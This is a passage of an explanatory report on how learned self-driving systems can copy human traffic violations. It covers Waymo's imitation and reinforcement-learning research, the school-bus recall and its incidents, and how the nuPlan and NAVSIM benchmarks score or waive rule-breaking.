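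Bansal and colleagues compared five versions, from imitation alone to the full method, on sets of 20 simulated scenarios. With a parked car in the way, the full method collided in 10% of scenarios, while the other four versions collided in about half. When the car started off-centre on a curve, imitation alone never recovered. Adding the altered paths let it recover in half of the scenarios, and the two versions that also gave imitation less weight recovered in all of them. Behind a slow car, however, the full method was not the best version, because it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

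All five versions handled stop signs well. The researchers then tested the final version on 20 scenarios, with the stop sign drawn in and again with it removed. It behaved correctly every time, so it was responding to the sign and not just to the look of the intersection. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and the researchers do not state what speed counted as a stop.

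None of the added losses concerned stop signs, so the network must have learned to stop from its demonstrators. This probably worked because they were experts who stopped. If Tesla is right that only 0.5% of ordinary drivers stop fully, a network trained the same way on customers' driving would have learned to roll through stop signs.

Speed limits had even less influence. The network received the limit as part of the drawing, but no loss penalised exceeding it. The imitation loss penalised any difference from the expert's speed, so if the expert went 5 mph over, a network that kept to the limit would score worse. The network gives a probability for each possible next position, so the researchers suggested that, in later work, software could discard the positions that would break the limit before choosing one. On a 30 mph road, the software would rule out any position more than 2.7 metres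 ahead, the distance a car covers in a fifth of a second at that speed.

### A reward for not crashing

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

The term on the left is the total reward *R* expected from driving in the simulator. The factor γ, which the researchers set to 0.92, makes later rewards count for less. The term on the right is the imitation objective, and λ sets its weight relative to the reward. Both terms guide the network in familiar scenes, but only the reward guides it in scenes that the human drivers never got into.

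The reward has two parts, both of which are zero or negative. If *d* is the gap in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision part is

min(*d* − 1, 0)

A gap of 40 cm therefore scores −0.6, and any gap over a metre scores 0. The off-road penalty begins when the car is within a metre of the edge of the road, and reaches −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles that Waymo's fleet drove in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. Since most segments were uneventful, the researchers used a program that predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would crash, or nearly crash, in each one. Every method did best after training on the hardest 10% of segments, and the table gives those results. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road.

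| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The researchers' main result is that the combined method failed 38% less often than imitation in the simulator on the hardest segments, and 55% less often than plain imitation from recordings. Over all segments, the combined method did no better than imitation in the simulator, so the reward mainly helped in the dangerous situations that recordings seldom show.

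The combined method also covered only 88% of the distance human drivers covered in the same time. Training penalized the network for coming close to other cars but did not reward it for arriving, which would encourage it to hang back. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably farther with no major loss of safety, but a large reward made it drive worse.

The reward's only traffic rule is to stay on the road. It doesn't cover red lights, stop signs, speed limits, right of way or lane direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the network "inherits" rule-following through imitation. Imitation would also teach it any rule-breaking in the human driving data.

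Waymo's breakdown of 40 failures for each of two methods suggests that leaving traffic rules out of the penalties can lead to crashes. Seven of the combined method's failures were collisions after the car had wrongly entered another lane, compared with none for imitation in the simulator. A network penalized for hitting a car but not for crossing a lane line may cross the line to avoid the car. Collisions after running a red light were rare for both methods, at one and two. The sample is small, and it counts only violations that ended in a crash, so a car that ran a red light at an empty intersection would have passed the test.

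### Why a silent reward leaves speeding in place

Suppose again that 60% of drivers on a road go 5 mph over the limit and 40% keep to it, and that neither speed brings the car near another vehicle or the edge of the road. The reward is then the same for both speeds, and only the imitation term depends on *q*, the probability of speeding. The best *q* is still 0.6, so reinforcement learning doesn't change this habit, which the reward ignores.

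Now suppose that engineers add a penalty *c* for speeding. Leaving aside the rest of the drive, training maximises

−*cq* + λ[0.6 log *q* + 0.4 log(1 − *q*)]

and the best *q* satisfies

0.6/*q* − 0.4/(1 − *q*) = *c*/λ

With a penalty equal to λ, the car speeds 37% of the time instead of 60%. A penalty of 10λ reduces this to 5.8%, and about 60λ reduces it to 1%. The probability never reaches zero, because the imitation term becomes very large when the network gives almost no probability to something people did. However, if the car always takes the most likely action, a penalty of just over 0.4λ stops it speeding altogether.

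Penalties are especially useful where good examples are scarce. If 99.5% of clips show no full stop, as Tesla's figure implies, a penalty of 10λ for failing to stop raises full stops to 90%. To reach 90% with weighting alone, each full stop would have to count 1,791 times. With a penalty, the network can also train in the simulator. Even a network that had copied drivers who mostly roll would make a full stop about once in 200 approaches, and the penalty would make full stops more common.

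The hard part is then detecting the violation. A program has to determine where the stop line is, whether the car came to a full stop and which speed limit applies. If it used the wrong limit, such as the 50 km/h that Tesla's system displayed on Brussels streets with a posted limit of 30, the penalty would allow the speeding it was meant to prevent.

A collision penalty may still reduce speeding indirectly in heavy traffic, where a fast car gets close to others. It does much less on an open road or at an empty intersection. The drivers Barnwal and colleagues filmed rolled through stop signs mostly when nobody else was around.

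### Copying a driver who could see more

Imitation may fall short partly because the human and the car do not perceive the same things. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) call this the imitation gap in *IGDrivSim*. In their example, a car that learned from drivers in clear weather would drive at the same speed in fog, although it cannot see far enough ahead to do so safely. It would have no clips of the slower driving it needs.

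For example, in a small maze, the demonstrator can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only nearby squares and must search. Because the demonstrator never searches, a learner that copies it never learns to search, and does worse than one that learned from a demonstrator with the same limited view.

The driving test used the Waymax simulator and Waymo's public recordings of city traffic. The researchers trained on about 153,000 nine-second scenes and tested on about 44,000. They limited what the car could perceive, then compared imitation alone with imitation plus a small amount of reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 for each moment the car overlapped another vehicle and −1 for each moment it was off the road.

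| What the car could perceive | Scenes with a collision, imitation alone | With reinforcement learning | Scenes with the car off the road, imitation alone | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Its own position, with an error of about 3 m | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
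| Only what lay within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Only what lay within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120-degree cone reaching 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the share of scenes in which the car left the road by 14–40%. Collisions fell by at most 6%, and hardly at all when the car could see only 4 metres around it. Collision rates are high for every version, perhaps partly because Waymo chose recordings in which road users interact.

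The penalties also made the car brake hard when a road line or a vehicle came into view. The human drivers had seen the same thing earlier and slowed smoothly. No recording contained that abrupt braking, but it suited the car's limited view.

The evidence that the gap in perception caused the failures is weaker. Reinforcement learning helped about as much when the car perceived everything as when it did not, and a car with only a 6-metre view went off the road less often than one with the full view. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recording differs from what a person perceives, since it leaves out sounds such as a horn. They may be right, but penalties for crashing might help any imitator, whatever it can see.

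A person who rolls through a stop sign has often looked down the side road first. If a hedge blocks the car's cameras, a network could copy the roll without the view that made it fairly safe. A collision penalty could teach the car to stop there, provided the simulator sometimes has another car pull out from behind the hedge.

### What Waymo says it does now

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a much larger system, in which a single large model underlies three others: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates how well the car drove. Waymo also uses the Critic's evaluations as training signals. Waymo (2026) added a simulator that generates camera and laser-scanner images of rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, so that the Driver can practise them.

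Waymo now enforces traffic law more broadly than it did with the 2022 reward. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), engineers tune the Critic to catch violations of traffic law as well as unsafe driving, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. A separate system in the car checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. This check can rule out violations that a penalty in training would only make less likely. Bansal and colleagues had suggested this approach for speed limits.

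Waymo does not publish how heavily the Critic weighs each kind of fault, or how it treats a car that slightly exceeds the speed limit to keep up with traffic. The company also has a commercial reason to stress these checks. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), it warned of the risks of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

### Passing stopped school buses

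A check against the law works only if the system understands the scene. American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed the extended crossing arm near students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side.

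Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

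If this account is right, the violation happened because a wrong prediction triggered the engineers' rule against blocking buses. In that case, the cars did not learn it from people. It appeared with one software release, and drivers who ignore a school bus probably seldom stop for it first. It was also not deliberately allowed, as Tesla's rolling stop was, because nobody at Waymo intended the cars to pass a bus that was loading children. The closest of the five origins is a recognition error, although the system misjudged the bus's next move, not necessarily its lights.

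Waymo updated all the cars between November 5 and 17 so that staying stopped for a school bus would take priority over getting out of its way. It told NHTSA of 12 traffic citations it had linked to the fault and reported no collisions. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company claimed that the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. The recall report mentions that Waymo reviewed how often people pass buses illegally, but it gives no figure.

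The violations continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a November 24 email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents the Austin school district had documented and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving there during the hours when children travel to and from school, as the district wanted. The count had reached 23 by late January, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the fault Waymo described cannot explain them.

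One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructs it from video. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a five-lane street in Austin. Three cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

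The Waymo car had stopped correctly, but a person made a recognition error in the procedure for resolving the car's uncertainty, and this led to the violation. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so recordings of Austin traffic would include some people breaking this rule. But nothing in this incident suggests that the Waymo car was copying them.

Waymo may also have had trouble recognising the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the Austin district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". A check against traffic law cannot catch this kind of error, because if the car wrongly detects the lights as off, the check finds no requirement to stop.

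The overall rate of violations seems low. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote in January that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000 a week, they had at least 36,000 encounters in the 18 weeks after mid-September, and the 32 violations would be at most about one in every 1,100 encounters. But he did not define an encounter, and if many were with buses whose lights were off, the rate among buses that the cars had to stop for would be higher. The 32 violations also come from only two school districts, whose buses have cameras.

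Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* dates a further incident to March 25, 2026. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update. The agency aims to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened on September 22, 2025, in the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault.

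### More assertive driving

Waymo has also made its cars bolder on purpose. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian said a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

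electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists illegal U-turns and rolling stops at stop signs among the newspaper's examples. It adds that Waymo confirmed the observations, but the explanation it reports from Ludwick is about assertiveness in general. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the presenter attributed the illegal turns and risky manoeuvres to the same change in programming. Waymo evidently chose a bolder style, but it is not established whether it also chose the rolling stops or got them as a side effect.

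In a system that learns from rewards, a new reward can easily weaken an existing penalty. Suppose again that 99.5% of recorded drivers fail to stop fully at stop signs, and that with a penalty of 10λ the car rolls through only 10% of them. If engineers then add a reward for progress, and rolling through saves enough time to earn 5λ, the net penalty falls to 5λ and the car rolls through 20% of stop signs. The engineers would have made a copied habit more common without changing the stop-sign penalty or deciding to allow rolling stops.

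Other explanations are possible. Waymo could have given more weight to clips of bolder drivers, or relaxed the check that compares planned paths with the law. The change could also be unrelated to the rolling stops, which witnesses may have started noticing only once the cars drove more boldly.

Waymo could find out by running the software from before and after the change through the same simulated stop signs. If only the newer version rolled through them, the engineers could undo its changes one at a time, starting with any reward for progress. They could also vary the traffic behind the car. A car that rolled more often with a queue behind it would probably be responding to a reward for not holding up traffic. One that rolled mostly when no crossing car was in sight would be driving much like the people Barnwal and colleagues filmed.

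## What public benchmarks show about human and learned rule-breaking

Outsiders cannot rerun Waymo's old software or look through Tesla's clips, and companies publish little about what their networks copied. Public benchmarks, which combine recorded human driving with a program that scores how a car drives, let researchers score the human driver and a network trained on human driving by the same rules. But the best-known benchmarks check few traffic rules, and one of them does not count certain violations if the human driver committed them too.

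### nuPlan's drivers and its score

Sonmez and colleagues used the nuPlan dataset to train a network to copy surrounding vehicles. The dataset's recordings come from company operators who drove by hand in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that the operators were told to drive naturally and safely. The nuPlan team left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have made the labels less accurate.

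The team's software worked out the colour of each traffic light afterwards from the traffic, not from the camera images. It marked a light green if vehicles were crossing in the direction that light controls. If a driver ran a red light, the software could have marked the light green and hidden the violation.

nuPlan's closed-loop test simulates 15 seconds of driving. The score for each scene is

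*C* × *A* × *D* × *M* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 4*S* + 2*K*) / 16

The four factors at the front are penalties. *C* is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and *A* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area (lanes, intersections and parking areas). *D*, for driving direction, falls to 0.5 if the car travels more than 2 metres into oncoming traffic and to 0 after 6 metres. *M* is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the recorded driver did. In the brackets, *T* is for keeping a safe time gap, *P* for progress, *S* for obeying the speed limit and *K* for comfort.

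A car can therefore lose its whole score for driving on the wrong side, but at most a quarter of it for speeding. The progress part can also lower a lawful car's score, because nuPlan measures progress relative to the recorded driver. If that driver went 10% over the limit throughout, a car that kept to the limit would cover 91% of the distance and lose 2.8 points out of 100. A car that copied the speeding would keep those points, but it would score higher than the lawful car only if its speed-limit score, *S*, stayed above 0.89.

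### The recorded human against imitators and written rules

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared several planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic that is more than twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

*a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

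where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap it wants. The planner takes the speed limit as the target. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a car on an empty road accelerates at 0.59 when it reaches 80% of the limit and stops accelerating at the limit. The planner handles a red light by treating it as a stationary obstacle. Engineers have written both laws into the program, and anyone can check them.

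The researchers then built PDM-Closed, which uses the formula to generate 15 plans by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane. It simulates all 15 and picks the best.

The table gives scores out of 100. The first column measures how closely each planner predicted what the human driver did. The second measures how well it drove when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and the third measures how well it drove when they could react.

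| Planner | Closeness to the human | Driving, recorded traffic | Driving, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human, replayed | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| Urban Driver (imitation) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (imitation) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open matched the human driver most closely but drove worse than either rule-based planner, partly because of distribution shift. In an example from Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Open predicted the lane the human chose, but its small errors added up and the car left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human, so its prediction was poor, but it stayed on the road.

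A version of PDM-Open that used only the car's current motion also drove worse when the researchers added its movements over the previous two seconds. Its closeness score rose from 69 to 72, but its driving score in reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar problem at stop signs, where a network could learn to continue whatever the car was already doing.

The rule-based planners had some advantages that a real car would not have. Every planner received a perfect map and the exact positions of other vehicles, so none could misread a sign. PDM-Closed also chooses its plan with a formula very close to nuPlan's grading formula, and in the last column the other cars drive by the Intelligent Driver Model too. The results show that copying people closely can produce bad driving, but they do not show that written rules would do better on a street.

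The human driver's scores are more useful for studying copied habits. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) gives the replayed human driver 97 for keeping to the speed limit, 98 for staying on the drivable area and 99 for driving in the right direction. A planner that drives almost identically to PDM-Closed scored 100 on speed and direction and 99 or 100 on the drivable area.

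The speed-limit score depends on how far and how long a car exceeds the limit, so a score of 97 does not mean that 3% of drivers were speeding. The researchers write that the recorded driver "frequently surpasses the speed-limit", so the high score probably reflects many small excesses. The other two figures count scenes more directly. A score of 98 for the drivable area means that the replayed car left it in about 2% of scenes, though some of those departures are simulation errors, because the controller occasionally drifts from the recorded path.

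nuPlan also offers a small test of law mismatch, since people drive on the left in Singapore. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained Urban Driver only on recordings from Las Vegas. Its closed-loop score in recorded traffic was 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore. They attribute the result in Singapore to left-hand traffic. That is plausible, but the fall in Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right, was already more than half as large.

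### How NAVSIM removes human violations

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, uses nuPlan's recordings to test networks that drive from camera images. The network sees one moment of a drive and plans the next four seconds. A program then simulates that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score as

*C* × *A* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K*) / 12

with the letters as before, except that progress is now relative to what PDM-Closed could achieve. The speed limit and driving direction have disappeared from the score. Neither this score nor nuPlan's covers stop signs or traffic lights.

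The human driver scores 94.8, with 100 for avoiding collisions, for staying on the drivable area and for safe time gaps. Nearly all the lost points are for progress, where the human scores 87.5. These scores are high partly because the researchers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, to eliminate labelling errors and scenes without an acceptable solution. A driver who leaves the drivable area scores 0, so this filter removed every scene in which the human did so. On the unfiltered recordings, the human scored 91.

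The filter applies to the 103,000 training scenes as well as the 12,000 test scenes, so a network trained on the filtered data never sees a human leave the road. Speeding, rolling stops and red-light violations stay in unless they lower one of the scored items.

This lets researchers measure violations that the network did not copy. TransFuser, an imitation network, stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of test scenes and planned to leave it in about 870 others, where the human had stayed on it. Its overall score was 84.0. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition, which extended TransFuser and also trained it to predict the scores of possible paths, reached 91.3. By January 2026, a network in *Driving on Registers* (2026) had reached 94.6, almost the human's score. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 89.1, so a learned planner can now beat it on NAVSIM.

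### The waiver in NAVSIM's second version

The second version of the benchmark, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), added penalties for driving against traffic and running red lights. It also replaced the comfort score with three items, one for lane keeping and two for different kinds of smoothness. Each of these has a weight of 2, while progress and safe time gaps each have a weight of 5.

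The researchers also added a waiver, so the program ignores the car's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. According to *CLOVER* (2026), an item counts as 1 if the human scored 0 on it, and otherwise keeps the car's own score.

Consider a street where a parked van blocks the lane and the recorded driver passes it by travelling 8 metres in the oncoming lane. The thresholds for driving direction are the same as in nuPlan, as *FPD-Drive* (2026) confirms, so the driver's score for that item is 0. Suppose that a network plans the same manoeuvre, gets 0.9 for progress, fails on lane keeping and does everything else perfectly. Without the waiver, its score is

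0 × (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0

With the waiver, driving direction and lane keeping both count as 1, assuming the human failed on lane keeping too:

1 × (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.969

The table gives the result for other distances, out of 100.

| Car's distance in the oncoming lane | No waiver | Waiver, human travelled 8 m there | Waiver, human travelled 4 m there |
|---|---|---|---|
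| 0 m | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 4 m | 42.2 | 96.9 | 48.4 |
| 8 m | 0 | 96.9 | 0 |

As the last column shows, the exact rule oddly gives the car more leeway when the human's violation was more serious. A human who travels 4 metres in the oncoming lane scores 0.5 on that item, not 0, so the waiver does not apply.

Cao and colleagues introduced the waiver so that the benchmark would not penalise reasonable manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle, or violations that exist only because of a labelling error. Both reasons are good, because without the waiver a network would score best by waiting behind the obstacle or by learning the mistakes in the map.

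But the program does not check why the human broke the rule. It would also waive the penalty if the driver had cut across the oncoming lane to save a second on a left turn. A network that broke rules only in the scenes where people do would score as well as one that never broke them. The researchers acknowledge this risk, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The waiver could be limited to cases where the recording shows something blocking the lane.

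The waiver removes the violations most likely to be copied habits and leaves those that the human did not commit in that scene. The difference between a network's scores with and without the waiver would therefore be a rough measure of copying. Labelling errors would inflate this measure, and it would miss habits that the network had learned in one place and used in another.

Published results are not always suitable for this. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks some scores separately because they come from an earlier version of the program, before a correction to the human filter. The waiver is also used outside academic competitions. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, documentation for the open-source driving software Autoware, describes the same score, in which failures that the human reference shares are suppressed.

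### Red lights that a blind car passes

The second version's traffic-light score hardly separates good systems from bad ones. In March 2026 the leaderboard included a baseline that uses no cameras and keeps its speed and direction whatever happens. It complied with traffic lights in 99.3% of the 450 recorded test scenes. The best networks complied in 100%, or about three more scenes.

NAVSIM v2 also tests each network on 5,462 artificial scenes, which show what the cameras would have seen from slightly different positions. In these scenes, the blind baseline scored 98.0% on traffic lights, and a camera-based network called NavFormer scored 97.6%. Driving direction was harder for the blind baseline, which scored 70.6% in the recorded scenes, while most of the networks scored above 98%.

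The test probably misses many red-light violations. Each plan covers only four seconds, so a car that starts far from the intersection will not reach it. A driver who runs a light that has just changed may also have triggered the waiver.

### Violations by trained networks

*SafeAuto* (2025) measures how often a language model breaks traffic rules when it predicts a car's next action from driving video. On BDD-X, a collection of human driving videos with written explanations, 11.64% of the basic model's predicted actions broke a rule. This fell to 8.44% with a better training loss, 5.90% when the model could look up similar recorded situations, and 4.50% with a final check against written rules.

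Most of the improvement came before the rule check, from changes meant to make the model's predictions more accurate. If matching the recorded drivers more closely reduced violations, those drivers presumably broke the rules less often than the basic model did, which suggests that many of the model's violations were its own mistakes. On a second dataset, DriveLM, where most scenes show cars driving straight ahead, the basic model's violation rate was only 1.03% and the first two changes did not help.

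The clearest claim of a copied habit comes from *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which checks a network against the UK Highway Code. Rule 125 requires drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. After imitation training, the network complied in 100% of scenes in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, in 98.4% of scenes with poor visibility, and in only 43.6% of scenes on icy roads. The researchers conclude that the network matched its demonstrations, which did not always follow the rule.

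The drop is large and affects only one condition, as a copied habit might. But the network may also have failed to recognise ice, which is much harder to see than rain. The imitation gap that Grislain and colleagues described could explain the drop too, because a person can feel the tyres slip and a network with cameras cannot. The demonstrations' compliance rate on icy roads would help to decide between these explanations, and a rate of about 44% would make copying the natural one.

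Networks can also break traffic rules without any human example. Researchers who use CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated streets, usually train networks on demonstrations by a program that knows where everything is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) counted up to 2.89 red-light violations per kilometre for one system and at most 0.21 for another, TransFuser. Most of these violations happened when the light had been red for a while, whereas people more often run a light that has just changed. TransFuser had the worst record at stop signs, with up to 1.54 violations per kilometre, so a system can do well on one rule and badly on another.

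High benchmark scores do not rule out such failures. Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 safety scenarios in CARLA for *Safe2Drive* and tested two leading systems on them. One scored 39.95, compared with 94.70 on its usual benchmark, and the other scored 41.00, compared with 85.07. The systems' faults included running red lights and braking late for pedestrians.

In self-play, copies of one policy drive among each other and learn by trial and error, without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested such a policy in 128 situations on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where it had to change lanes before a turn. It turned from the wrong lane once. Its left turns were less orderly because it changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds beforehand. Many human drivers also change lanes late, but this policy had no drivers to copy, so a resemblance to human behaviour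 is weak evidence of copying.

### Training against violations

Some teams now train their networks to avoid violations that training on human recordings does not discourage. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) combines human demonstrations with rule-based "teachers", programs that grade possible paths. It adds teachers for traffic lights and lane keeping because its developers found that training on the items in the original NAVSIM score could still lead to unsafe behaviour.

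The idea resembles the penalties in Waymo's research, but it applies when the car chooses between paths. As a simplified example, suppose that a network gives 0.7 to a path that runs a red light and 0.3 to one that stops, based on what people did in similar scenes. It also predicts a 0.05 chance that the first path is lawful and a 0.99 chance that the second is. Multiplying the two numbers for each path gives 0.035 and 0.297, so the car stops, even though the path that runs the light had the higher imitation score.

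*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) also trains on alternatives to the human's path, each with its own scores. One score covers driving direction, even though driving direction has no weight in the version of NAVSIM that the researchers used for part of their testing. On icy roads, training guided by the Highway Code raised the other network's compliance from 43.6% to 100%.

Obeying more rules can lower a network's benchmark score. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding a reward for respecting red lights cut a planner's violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six of its overall nuPlan scores fell, because nuPlan gives no credit for stopping at a red light and the stopped car presumably made less progress.

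The DriveZero rates count only scenes in which the human driver obeyed the light, which removes some labelling errors. Because they leave out human violations, the fall from 3.88% to 2.03% shows that a reward can correct a network's own mistakes, but not whether the same reward would remove a habit that most drivers share.

### What the recordings leave out

These tests barely cover stop signs, where human and lawful driving differ most. Neither nuPlan nor either version of NAVSIM scores them, and a four-second plan would be too short for many stops. A car braking from 30 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 6.7 seconds to stop. CARLA does score stop signs, but its demonstrations usually come from a program, and those cannot contain a human rolling stop.

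The simulations also depend on assumptions that nobody has tested on real roads. Cao and colleagues found that scores from NAVSIM's second version predicted nuPlan's closed-loop results well for 83 planners (*R*² = 0.8), but they do not claim the scores predict how a car will perform on the street. They left the traffic-light item out of that comparison because nuPlan does not support it.

nuPlan's drivers were also a special group. They were professionals on known routes, under instructions to drive safely, while most of Tesla's recordings come from customers who had no such instructions. A network that trains on nuPlan probably sees less speeding and fewer rolling stops than one that trains on a customer fleet without curation. Tesla's grading may make up some of the difference, but no public benchmark contains Tesla's clips, before or after grading.

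Outsiders could still use nuPlan to study speeding, because the dataset has the speed limit for many lanes and the speed of every recorded car. They could compare a network trained on all the clips with one trained only on clips in which the driver kept to the limit. They would have to match the two sets of clips for road type and traffic, or the networks might drive at different speeds because they had learned on different roads.
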